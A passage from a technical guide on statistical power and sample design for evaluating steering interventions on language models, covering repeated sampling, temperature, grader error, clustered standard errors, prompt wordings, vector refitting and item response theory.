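How much repeats help depends on the ratio of $\tau^2$ to $\omega^2$. Wang measured both on many pairs of models and found that within-item noise is usually the larger source of error in a paired comparison. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of the standard error from random answers. It was about one sixth for two training runs that started from the same model and were tested on software tasks. In that case, averaging 36 answers per task would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its value with one answer per task.

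Messing found nearly the opposite for the score of a single model on MMLU, where differences between items made up about 80% of the variance. The two results are compatible because items differ mostly in difficulty, which affects both versions of a model and largely cancels in a paired comparison. A mild intervention probably resembles Wang's closely related training runs, so repeats should help a lot. Repeats help less with a steering vector that has strong and opposite effects on different prompts. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so a separate pilot is needed to estimate the ratio for behaviors such as sycophancy.

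The observed variance of the item averages includes $\tau^2/K$, which a researcher must subtract when estimating $\omega^2$ from a pilot with few repeats. With five answers per question on MATH500, Wang's uncorrected estimates were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

Averaging also makes very small effects detectable. In another of Wang's examples, one model is right 60% of the time on every true/false question and a second model is right 61% of the time. Enough repeats will make that difference significant, although both models would score 100% if each gave its most common answer to each question.

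### Dividing a budget between items and repeats

Let $c_{\text{item}}$ be the cost of writing and checking a new item, and $c_{\text{ans}}$ the cost of generating and grading one answer from each version. Minimizing the standard error for a fixed budget gives the best number of answers per item:

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{item}}}{c_{\text{ans}}} \times \frac{\tau^2}{\omega^2}}$$

In Miller's example, $\tau^2$ is three times $\omega^2$. If a new item costs as much as 12 repeats, the best choice is $\sqrt{12 \times 3} = 6$ answers per item. If the researcher already has more items than the budget can cover, new items cost nothing extra, and it is best to collect one answer to each of as many items as possible. Within-item noise contributes $\tau^2/(nK)$ to the squared standard error, a term that depends only on the total number of answers, while between-item noise contributes $\omega^2/n$,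 which shrinks only with more items. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a similar result for tests of how prompt changes affect a grader.

Repeats become worthwhile once the items run out. Messing's procedure on MMLU first used all the available questions, then used the rest of the budget on new prompt wordings. A plan that only added questions stopped improving once it had used them all.

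Items with more variable answers need more repeats. *Position* (2025), a paper on measuring AI capability, recommends sampling every item a few times, then dividing the remaining budget in proportion to each item's estimated standard deviation. The first round needs enough samples to detect variation. If the model answers an item the same way 90% of the time, three samples will all match 73% of the time, and the item's estimated standard deviation will be zero.

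Two recent methods automate such choices. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a method that stops sampling an item once its estimate is precise or stable enough. In an evaluation with 200 items and 10 repeats, this removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials across nine settings without changing the overall conclusions. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the agreement between repeated runs to tighten confidence intervals. With 1,100 outputs per model on a coding benchmark, its intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. Both methods help most when repeated answers vary little.

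### Why a lower temperature is not a remedy

The sampling temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely word, which removes within-item variance and makes repeats pointless. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce within-item variance, because this may shift the variance to differences between items.

Suppose that at temperature 1 a model's probability of answering "true" is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The between-item variance is 1/12 and the within-item variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature 0, probabilities above one half become 1 and the rest become 0. This removes the within-item variance but raises the between-item variance to 1/4, so the total is unchanged. A test with one answer per item is no more precise, and the researcher can no longer reduce the noise by averaging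 repeated answers to each item.

Lowering the temperature can also change the score itself. If the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1 across items, the average score is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0. Wang found that on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, within-item noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and between-item noise at 0.2, but the total was similar. The right temperature for a test is the one at which people will use the model.

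### Token probabilities and graded text

For a multiple-choice item, the researcher can read the model's probability for each answer letter instead of sampling an answer. This removes all within-item variance without changing the average score. In Miller's evenly spread example, it cuts the variance of a single model's score by two thirds, as much as unlimited repeats would. This method works only if the model answers in its first token (a word or part of a word), without reasoning first.

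Many steering studies use the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives each possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* defines the measure for prompt $x_i$ as

$$m(x_i) = \mathrm{logit}(y^{+}) - \mathrm{logit}(y^{-})$$

where $y^{+}$ is the answer that shows the behavior and $y^{-}$ is the opposite answer. The effect of steering is the change in $m$. This measure is precise but hard to interpret, because the same change can matter a lot or hardly at all. When only two answers are possible, raising $m$ from −1 to 1 raises the probability of the behavior from 27% to 73%, while raising it from 4 to 6 only raises the probability from 98.2% to 99.8%. A study that uses logit differences should also report the change in probability.

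Graded open-ended text is closer to real use but noisier, since both the answer and the grade can vary. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) calls it the standard setting for activation steering. The paper also includes a multiple-choice test scored from logits, so that its conclusions do not depend entirely on a grader.

### Does multiple-choice steering carry over to open text?

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) argued in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* that multiple-choice tests may overstate how well steering works. In one example, a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) made Llama 2 authorize a change to its tone when the prompt offered choices A and B, but the steered model declined the change when the prompt didn't include the choices.

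Pres and colleagues then used a different measure. For each of 50 open-ended prompts, GPT-4 wrote one continuation that showed the behavior and one that opposed it. They measured how steering changed the model's likelihood of each continuation on a rescaled log scale. A good intervention should make the matching continuation more likely and the opposing one less likely. Inference-time intervention, which adjusts selected parts of the model to make it more truthful, raised the matching continuations by 0.08 and lowered the opposing ones by 0.08 on the hardest quarter of the continuations. Contrastive activation addition for corrigibility lowered the opposing continuations by 0.04 but also lowered the matching ones by 0.01. For myopia, a preference for immediate rewards, it lowered the opposing continuations by 0.05 and the matching ones by 0.02. They concluded that some interventions are less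 effective than earlier reports suggested.

The evidence for this is suggestive but weak. The gap between matching and opposing continuations still moved in the intended direction, by 0.03 for both behaviors. With 50 prompts, the hardest quarter contains only about a dozen continuations of each kind, and the results table has no standard errors. The continuations also came from GPT-4, so Llama 2 might never write anything like them.

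In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025), vectors built from average differences performed best on most datasets, both in multiple choice and in open text that GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10. The ranking of methods can therefore carry over from multiple choice to open text, even if effect sizes do not.

Raj took vectors chosen on multiple-choice items and tested them on open text, with 24 prompts per behavior and four models. A grader that did not know which responses were steered scored each from 0 to 4:

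| Behavior | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering reduced refusal but did not increase it, and steering in either direction slightly raised the hallucination score.

The training examples may explain part of this failure. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) built vectors from the model's own open-ended responses instead of answer letters. They used 32 test prompts per behavior. On Llama 3.1 8B, one of Raj's four models, the hallucination score rose from 0.26 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison is loose because Hundia and colleagues required only fluent text, while Raj also limited the loss of capability.

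Token probabilities take little compute to measure, so they are a good way to screen many layers and strengths. A claim about open-ended behavior needs a separate test on open-ended text, with a sample size based on the noise in that test.

### How grader error weakens a test

A grader's sensitivity (Se) is the share of responses showing the behavior that it marks correctly. Its specificity (Sp) is the share of responses without the behavior that it marks correctly. If the true rate of the behavior is $\theta$, the grader reports on average

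$$p = \theta\,\mathrm{Se} + (1-\theta)(1-\mathrm{Sp})$$

If the grader is equally accurate with and without the intervention, subtracting one rate from the other gives

$$\text{measured effect} = (\mathrm{Se} + \mathrm{Sp} - 1) \times \text{true effect}$$

The factor Se + Sp − 1 is called Youden's J. If sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) are both 0.9, J is 0.8 and a true effect of 10 points appears as 8. The number of items needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so this shrinkage alone multiplies that number by $1/0.8^2$, or about 1.6.

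In a paired yes/no test, the increase in required items is usually larger, because grading mistakes create false disagreements. If 25% of answers truly change and the grader's mistakes on the two versions are independent, the measured disagreement rate is 34%. Detecting a true 5-point effect then takes about 1,660 items instead of 780, or 2.1 times as many. If 10% of answers truly change, it takes 3.9 times as many, and if 40% do, 1.7 times as many. The increase is smaller if the two versions often produce identical answers and the grader gives identical answers the same grade.

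A standard correction recovers the true rate, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}{\mathrm{Se} + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}$$

Correcting for grader error fixes the size of the estimated effect but doesn't restore the lost power, because it enlarges the estimate and its standard error by the same factor. The researcher usually has to estimate the grader's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) from human-labeled responses, which adds uncertainty.

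### How many ratings each item needs

More ratings per response can average out random grading mistakes. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated the trade-off between using more items and collecting more ratings per item. They fitted statistical models to datasets of human judgments, such as toxicity ratings with five raters per item. They then generated ratings for an ideal system and a slightly worse one, and checked how reliably a significance test could detect the difference.

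Five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common metrics. With 1,000 items, a test based on mean absolute error needed at least 25 ratings per item, or 25,000 in total, to reach significance. For a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item could work better than spreading them over more items.

The best split between items and ratings per item depended on the metric. More ratings per item worked better for mean absolute error, which is the average distance between a system's mean response and the mean human rating, and for a metric that compares the full distributions of responses. More items worked better when the metric was the number of items on which one system came closer to the human ratings.

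The advice to put items first applies to a simple difference between averages, where noise cancels across items. Noise in an absolute distance doesn't cancel this way because the distance is never negative. Two noisy averages look some distance apart even if their true values are equal, and adding items does not remove that distance. A steering study that reports an average change in grades should therefore still favor more items over more ratings per item, but a study that measures how closely a model matches a range of human opinion needs many ratings per item.

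### When the intervention misleads the grader

Grading errors are more harmful when their rates differ between the two versions. Suppose 30% of responses show a behavior with or without steering, but steering makes the text stranger, so the grader's specificity falls from 0.9 to 0.8. The grader then wrongly marks an extra 10% of the responses without the behavior, and the measured effect is +7 points although the true effect is zero. Adding items makes this false positive more likely. If the two versions' grades differ on 34% of items, a test with about 540 items has 80% power to detect the spurious effect.

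*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how large such a bias can be when a grader compares two models. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one grader's raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind, with a 95% interval from −17.3 to −7.9. That grader's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting both models with the same Se and Sp moved the estimated difference further from the truth, to −33.0 points. A method that used human labels for each model's own answers correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points. A steering study should likewise check its grader against human labels separately for steered and unsteered text.

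Strong steering often produces garbled text, which graders can mistake for the target behavior. In an example from Hundia and colleagues, a corrigibility vector at high strength made Gemma agree to a change and then repeat one question over and over. The grader gave the response +3 for corrigibility, on a scale from −5 to 5, and 0 out of 2 for fluency. Hundia and colleagues therefore kept a steering setting only if more than 28 of 32 responses were at least somewhat fluent. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) instead gives the grader a separate "corrupted" label for nonsense. Its grader agreed with a human annotator on 94% of the sampled responses.

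Steering can also stop a model from answering in the format a scoring program requires. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied the realization effect, the finding that people take more risk after a loss on paper than after one they have settled. They steered Gemma 3 4B along a direction that separates settled from open outcomes, then asked it for exactly two whole numbers: a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk rating from 1 to 5. The steered model often gave only one number or added extra ones.

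The rate of these failures varied with the language model that the prompts came from. At one steering strength, 106 of 216 responses broke the format with prompts from Sonnet, compared with 46 of 216 with prompts from GPT-5.4. At that strength, the average wager rose by 11.80 francs across all the pairs of answers that the program could read, and by 7.22 francs across the pairs with exactly two numbers. The median change was zero in both cases, and Walsh and Barkett concluded that steering did not reliably control risk-taking.

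They consider the two-number subset more reliable, and it avoids misread answers. But it keeps only the prompts on which the steered model followed instructions, and these may differ from the rest. At each strength, about a quarter of the 648 prompts gave no usable pair. In the worst case, the missing pairs could move the average wager by about 260 francs in either direction, while the observed averages moved by 7 to 15 francs.

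Dropping failed responses can affect the results even when there are few of them. Raj excluded 12 of 288 prompt-and-model combinations because at least one response never ended. That is only 4% overall, but all 12 came from Llama 3.1 and included 7 of its 24 refusal prompts. It is safer to keep every prompt in the analysis, count failed responses as a separate outcome and report their rate with and without the intervention.

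## How many behaviors, prompt wordings and fitted interventions to test

Suppose a researcher tests a steering method on one model, using 1,000 sycophancy prompts and a grader that makes no mistakes. The test gives a precise estimate of how much the method changes sycophancy in that model. It gives almost no information about its effect on refusal, honesty or any other behavior, because the sample includes only one behavior.

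### What each claim has to sample

A test can sample items, behaviors, prompt wordings, models and fits. The prompt wording is the system prompt, instructions and answer format that surround the items, and it usually stays the same throughout a test. A fit is one run of the procedure that turns training data into an intervention, such as computing a steering vector from 250 examples. Another set of 250 examples would give a slightly different vector.

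A claim needs replication at every level over which it generalizes:

| Claim | Levels to sample |
|---|---|
| This vector makes this model more sycophantic on prompts in this format | Items |
| It does so however a developer words the system prompt | Items, wordings |
| This recipe produces vectors that make this model more sycophantic | Items, fits |
| This recipe can steer this model's behaviors in general | Items, behaviors |
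| This recipe can steer language models' behaviors in general | Items, behaviors, models |

A claim about behaviors in general needs only one fit per behavior. Each behavior then has its own vector, so the spread between behaviors already includes any random variation from fitting.

### The variance with several behaviors

Let $\sigma_B^2$ be the variance of an intervention's true effect across behaviors, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the item-by-item differences within a behavior. With $B$ behaviors and $m$ items for each, the average effect has a variance of

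$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{B} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Bm}$$

Adding items to each behavior shrinks only the second term. Suppose the effect has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across behaviors, and the intervention changes 25% of answers, so $\sigma^2$ is about 0.25. For seven behaviors with 50 items each, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.15^2}{7} + \frac{0.25}{350}} \approx 0.063$$

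and the minimum detectable effect, at 2.80 standard errors, is about 18 points. The table compares three designs.

| Design | Total items | Minimum detectable effect (points) | With the t-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 behaviors × 50 items | 350 | 17.6 | 21.1 |
| 7 behaviors × 500 items | 3,500 | 16.1 | 19.3 |
| 40 behaviors × 50 items | 2,000 | 7.3 | 7.5 |

Testing ten times as many items on the same seven behaviors barely reduces the minimum detectable effect, but testing forty behaviors more than halves it with fewer items in total.

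The last column accounts for the need to estimate the spread between behaviors from the data. With seven behaviors, the cutoff for significance rises from 1.96 to 2.45 standard errors. The estimate of the spread is also rough. If seven behaviors show a standard deviation of 15 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 33.

A spread of 15 points is realistic. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,000 prompts per behavior. Another language model scored each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behavior. On average, steering beat prompting by 2.9 points for personality traits and by 1.9 for misaligned behaviors such as deception. It fell behind by 21.6 points for persona archetypes such as pirates and by 37.7 for public figures such as Marie Curie. The standard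 deviation of these four averages is about 20 points, and individual behaviors differed by more. Anyone who tested only personality traits and misaligned behaviors would have concluded that steering works as well as prompting.

The 1,000 prompts per behavior added little to the precision of the overall average. If effects have a standard deviation of 20 points across behaviors and 50 points across prompts, the standard error is 2.8 points with 1,000 prompts per behavior and 3.0 points with 50.

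The best number of items per behavior depends on costs, just as the best number of answers per item does:

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{behavior}}}{c_{\text{item}}} \times \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_B^2}}$$

Adding a behavior means collecting training examples, fitting and tuning a vector, and checking the grader. If that takes as much work as 100 items, then for estimating the average effect, the best choice in this example is about 33 items per behavior. Drawing a separate conclusion about each behavior requires several hundred items per behavior and a correction for multiple tests.

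### Clustered standard errors and the design effect

The same problem arises whenever items come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, translations of one question or paraphrases of one request. Scores within a group tend to rise and fall together, so another item from the same group adds less information than an unrelated item would. Clustered standard errors allow for this. Miller gives a formula that amounts to adding up the deviations from the average within each group, then squaring the group totals:

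$$T_g = \sum_{i \in g}\left(s_i - \bar{s}\right), \qquad \mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g} T_g^2}$$

$s_i$ is the score on item $i$, $\bar{s}$ is the overall average and $T_g$ is the total for group $g$. In a paired comparison, the difference on each item replaces the score. If scores within groups are unrelated, the deviations in a group partly cancel and the result is close to the usual standard error. If all items in a group always get the same score, the deviations add up without cancelling and each group counts as a single observation.

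Miller measured the ratio of the clustered to the usual standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM has the same math problems in ten languages. The last column shows roughly how many independent questions would give the same precision.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered ÷ usual standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
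|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 700 |

These ratios apply to a single model's score. In a paired comparison, grouping matters only if the intervention's effect is similar within groups, so a researcher should measure the ratio on the paired differences. A pilot to estimate this ratio should draw whole groups, as Miller recommends, because single items from different groups would not show how strongly the items in a group are related.

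For groups of equal size $m$, the square of the ratio is called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $\rho$, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. In the steering example, the groups are behaviors and $\rho$ is 0.0225/(0.0225 + 0.25), or about 0.08. Even a correlation this small greatly reduces the effective sample size. With 50 items per behavior, the design effect is 5, so 350 items are equivalent to about 69 independent ones. With 500 items per behavior, the design effect is 42, and 3,500 items are equivalent to about 83. With seven behaviors, the effective sample size can't exceed about 85, however many items are used.

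Ignoring the grouping of items by behavior produces false positives. Suppose an intervention's effect is positive for some behaviors and negative for others, and averages zero across all of them. A researcher who tests seven behaviors and treats every item as independent will find a significant effect 38% of the time with 50 items per behavior and 76% of the time with 500. Adding items makes a false positive more likely because it gives a more precise estimate of the average effect on those seven behaviors, which differs from zero by chance.

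Clustered standard errors are unreliable with only a few groups. With seven behaviors of equal size as the groups, Miller's formula gives a standard error about 7% too small, and the 1.96 cutoff is too lenient. A simple alternative is to average the effect within each behavior and run a t-test on the seven averages.

### Are test materials a fixed set or a random sample?

Psychologists have argued about this problem for more than fifty years. Herbert Clark named it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in a 1973 article. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) explains it with a thought experiment that Clark took from Coleman. Suppose people are equally good at spelling nouns and verbs. One researcher picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many participants, and finds that they spell the nouns significantly better. Another researcher picks different words and finds significantly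 better spelling for the verbs. Both results are true of the words tested, and more participants would make both more significant, but neither result supports a claim about nouns and verbs in general.

Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments of this kind in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. They found that tests allowing for variation between participants or between items, but not both, could in extreme cases produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives.

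*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) recommends a mixed model as a general solution. This is a regression that estimates the variation between participants and the variation between stimuli at the same time. Some evaluations of language models now use this approach. *DEPART* (2026) analyzes 7 models, about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages in a single mixed model. It includes terms for pairs, such as a particular model in a particular language, but not for combinations of all three. With only one score for each three-way combination, no analysis could tell real variation between those combinations from noise. To separate the effect of wording from item noise, a steering study likewise needs several items for each combination of behavior and wording.

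Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, replied that researchers often misapplied Clark's argument. If an experiment carefully matches its materials across conditions, differences between items can't be mistaken for an effect of the condition. A paired test of an intervention is the extreme case of matching because it uses the same items in both conditions, so differences in item difficulty can't cause the nouns-and-verbs error. But matching doesn't make a result general, because if the intervention's true effect differs between items or behaviors, another sample would give a different average.

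Some claims don't need to generalize to other behaviors. A company might want to know only how a vector affects the seven behaviors that its policy names. Those seven are not a sample from a larger set, so the between-behavior term drops out of the variance. The minimum detectable effect is then 7.5 points with 50 items per behavior and 2.4 points with 500, compared with 18 and 16 for a claim about behaviors in general. The narrower claim is often more useful, but it doesn't extend to other behaviors. Wolsiefer describes the same limit in psychology experiments that ignore variation between stimuli, where the results extend to new participants only if the stimuli are exactly the same.

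Researchers who report an average over seven behaviors should therefore specify which claim they are making. If they chose the behaviors because earlier work had steered them successfully, a correct between-behavior standard error will not remove the bias from that choice.

### How much the effect varies from item to item

An intervention's effect can also vary within a behavior. Suppose two steering vectors both raise the average probability of a sycophantic answer by 10 points. The first raises it by 10 points on every prompt, while the second raises it by 50 points on 60% of prompts and lowers it by 50 points on the other 40%. Item-level effect variation, which is $\omega$ in the formula for repeated answers, is zero for the first vector and 49 points for the second. Even with unlimited repeated answers, detecting the second vector's average effect would take about 190 prompts. A developer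 would also want to know about this variation because the second vector has the opposite of its intended effect on 40% of prompts.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured this variation for contrastive activation addition on 40 datasets, each covering one behavior. Most came from a collection of multiple-choice questions written by a language model, with 1,000 questions per behavior. Unusually for this field, they chose some of the datasets at random, drawing three from each category of persona questions, and then added those that earlier steering work had used.

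They computed each vector from 40% of a dataset, chose settings on another 10% and tested on the remaining 50%. Their two main models were the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they measured the logit difference between the two answers at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. A positive slope means the vector works as intended on that question.

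The slopes varied widely within every behavior, and some were negative. In several datasets, almost half of the questions moved in the wrong direction. The questions in some datasets fell into two clusters, so the average effect described neither well.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. In some datasets, the effect depended heavily on whether the target answer was labeled A or B, or whether it was "Yes" or "No". Tan and colleagues had balanced these labels in the training data, so balancing the training data is not enough to prevent the problem. A study should also balance the labels in the test set and report the effect separately for each one.

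Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, ran a similar test on 36 of these behaviors with Llama 2 7B. They used 250 training questions and 500 test questions per behavior, and seven types of training prompt. Steering moved about a third of the test questions in the wrong direction, ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviors. In Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the share moved in the wrong direction was between 29% and 43% depending on the type of training prompt. It was 9.5% to 22.5% for the six behaviors easiest to steer and around half for the six hardest. For the six hardest, the average effect was negative with some training prompts.

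These studies measure logits instead of sampling answers, so none of the spread comes from randomness in the model's answers. But a shift in the wrong direction doesn't always change the answer. A logit difference that falls from 5.0 to 4.9 counts as a failure, although the model still almost always gives the target answer, so the share of answers that flip the wrong way must be smaller than a third.

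The share of items that move the wrong way also indicates how many items a test needs. If the effects follow a bell curve, this share determines the ratio of their standard deviation to their average. When one third of items move the wrong way, the standard deviation is 2.3 times the average, and about 42 items are enough to detect the average effect with 80% power. The test needs about 250 items when the share is 43%, and about 3,100 when it is 48%. A test set of 500 questions is therefore ample for most of these behaviors but too small for the hardest. The bell curve is a poor approximation for datasets with two clusters.

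Reporting the share itself requires more items. With 50 test items, a share of one third has a margin of error of about 13 points, and with 500 items about 4 points. The overall figure from Braun and colleagues is based on 18,000 questions for each type of training prompt, which would give a margin of 0.7 points if the questions were independent. But the questions are grouped into 36 behaviors with very different shares. If the standard deviation between behaviors is 12 points, which fits the reported range, the margin for behaviors in general is about 4 points.

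### Prompt wordings

Small changes in wording can shift a model's score far beyond the reported error bars. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4, now an old model, to count how often "mango" appeared in lists of 20 words. It was right 48.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 76.2% when it came after. Each figure comes from 500 trials, with a margin of error of about 4.4 points. When the lists contained "airedale" and "aspidistra" instead of "mango" and "peach", accuracy with the question before the list fell to 29.6%. The margin of error covers only the random choice of lists, so Ball and colleagues regard it as a lower bound on the real uncertainty.

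A change in prompt wording matters in a paired comparison if it changes the intervention's effect, since an equal shift in the scores with and without the intervention cancels out. Tan and colleagues tested this by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behavior, either in the system prompt or in the user's message, and then applying steering vectors computed under different instructions. The ranking of behaviors by steerability stayed fairly stable, with a rank correlation between the original and changed prompts of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Steering was weaker on average under the changed prompts, especially for Qwen. Vectors also tended to transfer better between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved similarly. This is a drawback in practice, because developers often want to steer a model toward something it doesn't normally do.

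For a claim about one behavior, the variance can include wordings and fits:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma_W^2}{W} + \frac{\sigma_F^2}{F} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Here $W$ is the number of wordings, $F$ the number of fits and $n$ the total number of items, while $\sigma_W$ and $\sigma_F$ measure how much the average effect varies between wordings and between fits. Suppose $\sigma_W$ is 5 points, $\sigma_F$ is 3 points, and a test has 500 items with 25% disagreement. The formula with items alone gives a minimum detectable effect of 6.3 points. With one wording and one fit, the minimum for a claim that covers other wordings and fits is 17.5 points. Spreading the same 500 items evenly over five wordings and five fits reduces it to 9.6 points with no additional model answers. Using the t-distribution would raise that figure somewhat, since five wordings give only a rough estimate of $\sigma_W$.

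Each wording still needs many items or repeated answers. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that researchers who collect only one response per prompt can mistake random variation for an effect of the wording.

### Refitting the intervention on new training data

A steering vector computed from few examples depends heavily on which examples the researcher used. Braun and colleagues compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With 5 to 30 training examples, vectors for the same behavior varied so much that the variation hid the differences between types of training prompt. With 200 to 500 examples, the similarity between refits exceeded 0.99.

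In his thesis, Braun computed a reference vector for each of the 36 behaviors from 500 pairs of activations. He then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 times at each size, and compared the resulting vectors with the reference. For most behaviors, the average similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. He concludes that about 150 pairs are enough for a stable vector in most cases.

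That conclusion is somewhat optimistic, because every subset came from the same 500 pairs as the reference vector. A rough calculation that allows for the overlap suggests that when the similarity to the reference is 0.95, two vectors computed from separate sets of 150 pairs would have a similarity of only about 0.86. Vectors for easily steered behaviors also stabilized with fewer pairs, so the behaviors with the weakest effects have the noisiest vectors.

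A stable vector does not necessarily steer well. When Braun used training prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behavior and left out the answer, vectors from just 10 pairs already had a similarity above 0.95 to the reference for most behaviors, but they steered no better than vectors from other types of training prompt. Some of this stability may be artificial. If every training example contains the same instruction, refitting on new examples doesn't test how much the vector depends on the instruction's wording. Vectors for the same behavior from different types of training prompt had similarities of only 0.07 to 0.86.

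Vectors that pointed in different directions often had similar average effects. For many pairs of prompt types, the effects of the vectors built from them had a correlation above 0.8 across behaviors. Across individual questions, the correlations were much lower, and some were negative. So which prompts a vector steers the wrong way depends partly on how the researcher built the vector.

Cosine similarity is therefore a poor substitute for measuring behavior. A direct approach is to fit the intervention on several separate training samples, test each version, and report the spread of the effects. Refitting takes little compute for a steering vector but much more for fine-tuning, where each refit is a new training run with a different random seed and preferably different data.

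### More models do not replace more behaviors

Tan and colleagues found that behaviors that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in others. The rank correlation between Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B was 0.77, and correlations were also high in a comparison that included Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B. Testing a second model therefore adds little information about how a method works on other behaviors. If 0.77 is treated as an ordinary correlation, testing seven behaviors on two models gives about as much information as testing eight behaviors on one.

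Two models are also far too few for a claim about models in general, because the cutoff for significance is then 12.7 standard errors. Most studies would do better to treat their models as a fixed set and report the result for each.

The number of behaviors also limits attempts to explain why some are easier to steer. Bas and Novak examined whether steering works better when positive and negative training examples are further apart. Across their 50 behaviors the correlation was −0.045, and they concluded that the distance has negligible predictive value. But the sample size is 50 behaviors, not 50,000 responses, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 with 80% power would take about 85 behaviors. Braun's thesis found that behaviors with better-separated examples were easier to steer. Both results may be right, because Braun divided the distance by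 the spread of the examples.

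## How item response theory selects informative items

Some items help much more than others, but the sample-size formulas treat all the items for one behavior as interchangeable. If every model refuses a harmful request, including that request in a test doesn't help show which models refuse more readily. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for human exams, is a family of statistical models that predict each response from a property of the respondent and properties of the item. Researchers use it to pick short tests that measure this property of a language model almost as precisely as a full benchmark does.

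### The two-parameter model

The usual version for yes/no scores places every language model at a position $\theta$ on a scale. Each item has a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$. The probability of a positive response is

$$p = \mathrm{logistic}\big(a(\theta - b)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

A positive response is whatever the scoring counts as 1, such as a correct answer or a refusal. When a model's position equals the item's difficulty, the probability of a positive response is 50%. When the model's position is one unit higher, the probability is 73% if the discrimination is 1 and 95% if the discrimination is 3.

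The scale has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding the same number to every position and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Researchers usually give the models in the study an average position of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A position of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average of those models.

Some versions add a third parameter, a minimum probability that allows for lucky guesses. A fourth sets a maximum below 100%.

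### How much information one item gives

A response helps to locate a model if its probability changes steeply with position and if the response is not too noisy. The slope of the curve is $a\,p(1-p)$, and the variance of a yes/no response is $p(1-p)$. Item information is the squared slope divided by the variance:

$$I(\theta) = \frac{\left[a\,p(1-p)\right]^2}{p(1-p)} = a^2\,p(1-p)$$

Information adds up across items, and the standard error of a model's estimated position is 1 divided by the square root of the total. The table compares three items for a model at position 0 and a stronger model at position 2.

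| Item | Discrimination | Difficulty | Probability at 0 | Information at 0 | Probability at 2 | Information at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, medium | 2 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 98% | 0.07 |
| Blunt, medium | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0.06 | 73% | 0.05 |
| Sharp, hard | 2 | 2 | 2% | 0.07 | 50% | 1.00 |

To estimate the position of the model at 0 with a standard error of 0.3, a researcher needs 12 items like the sharp medium one, 178 like the blunt one or 158 like the hard one. For the stronger model, the hard item is by far the most informative of the three.

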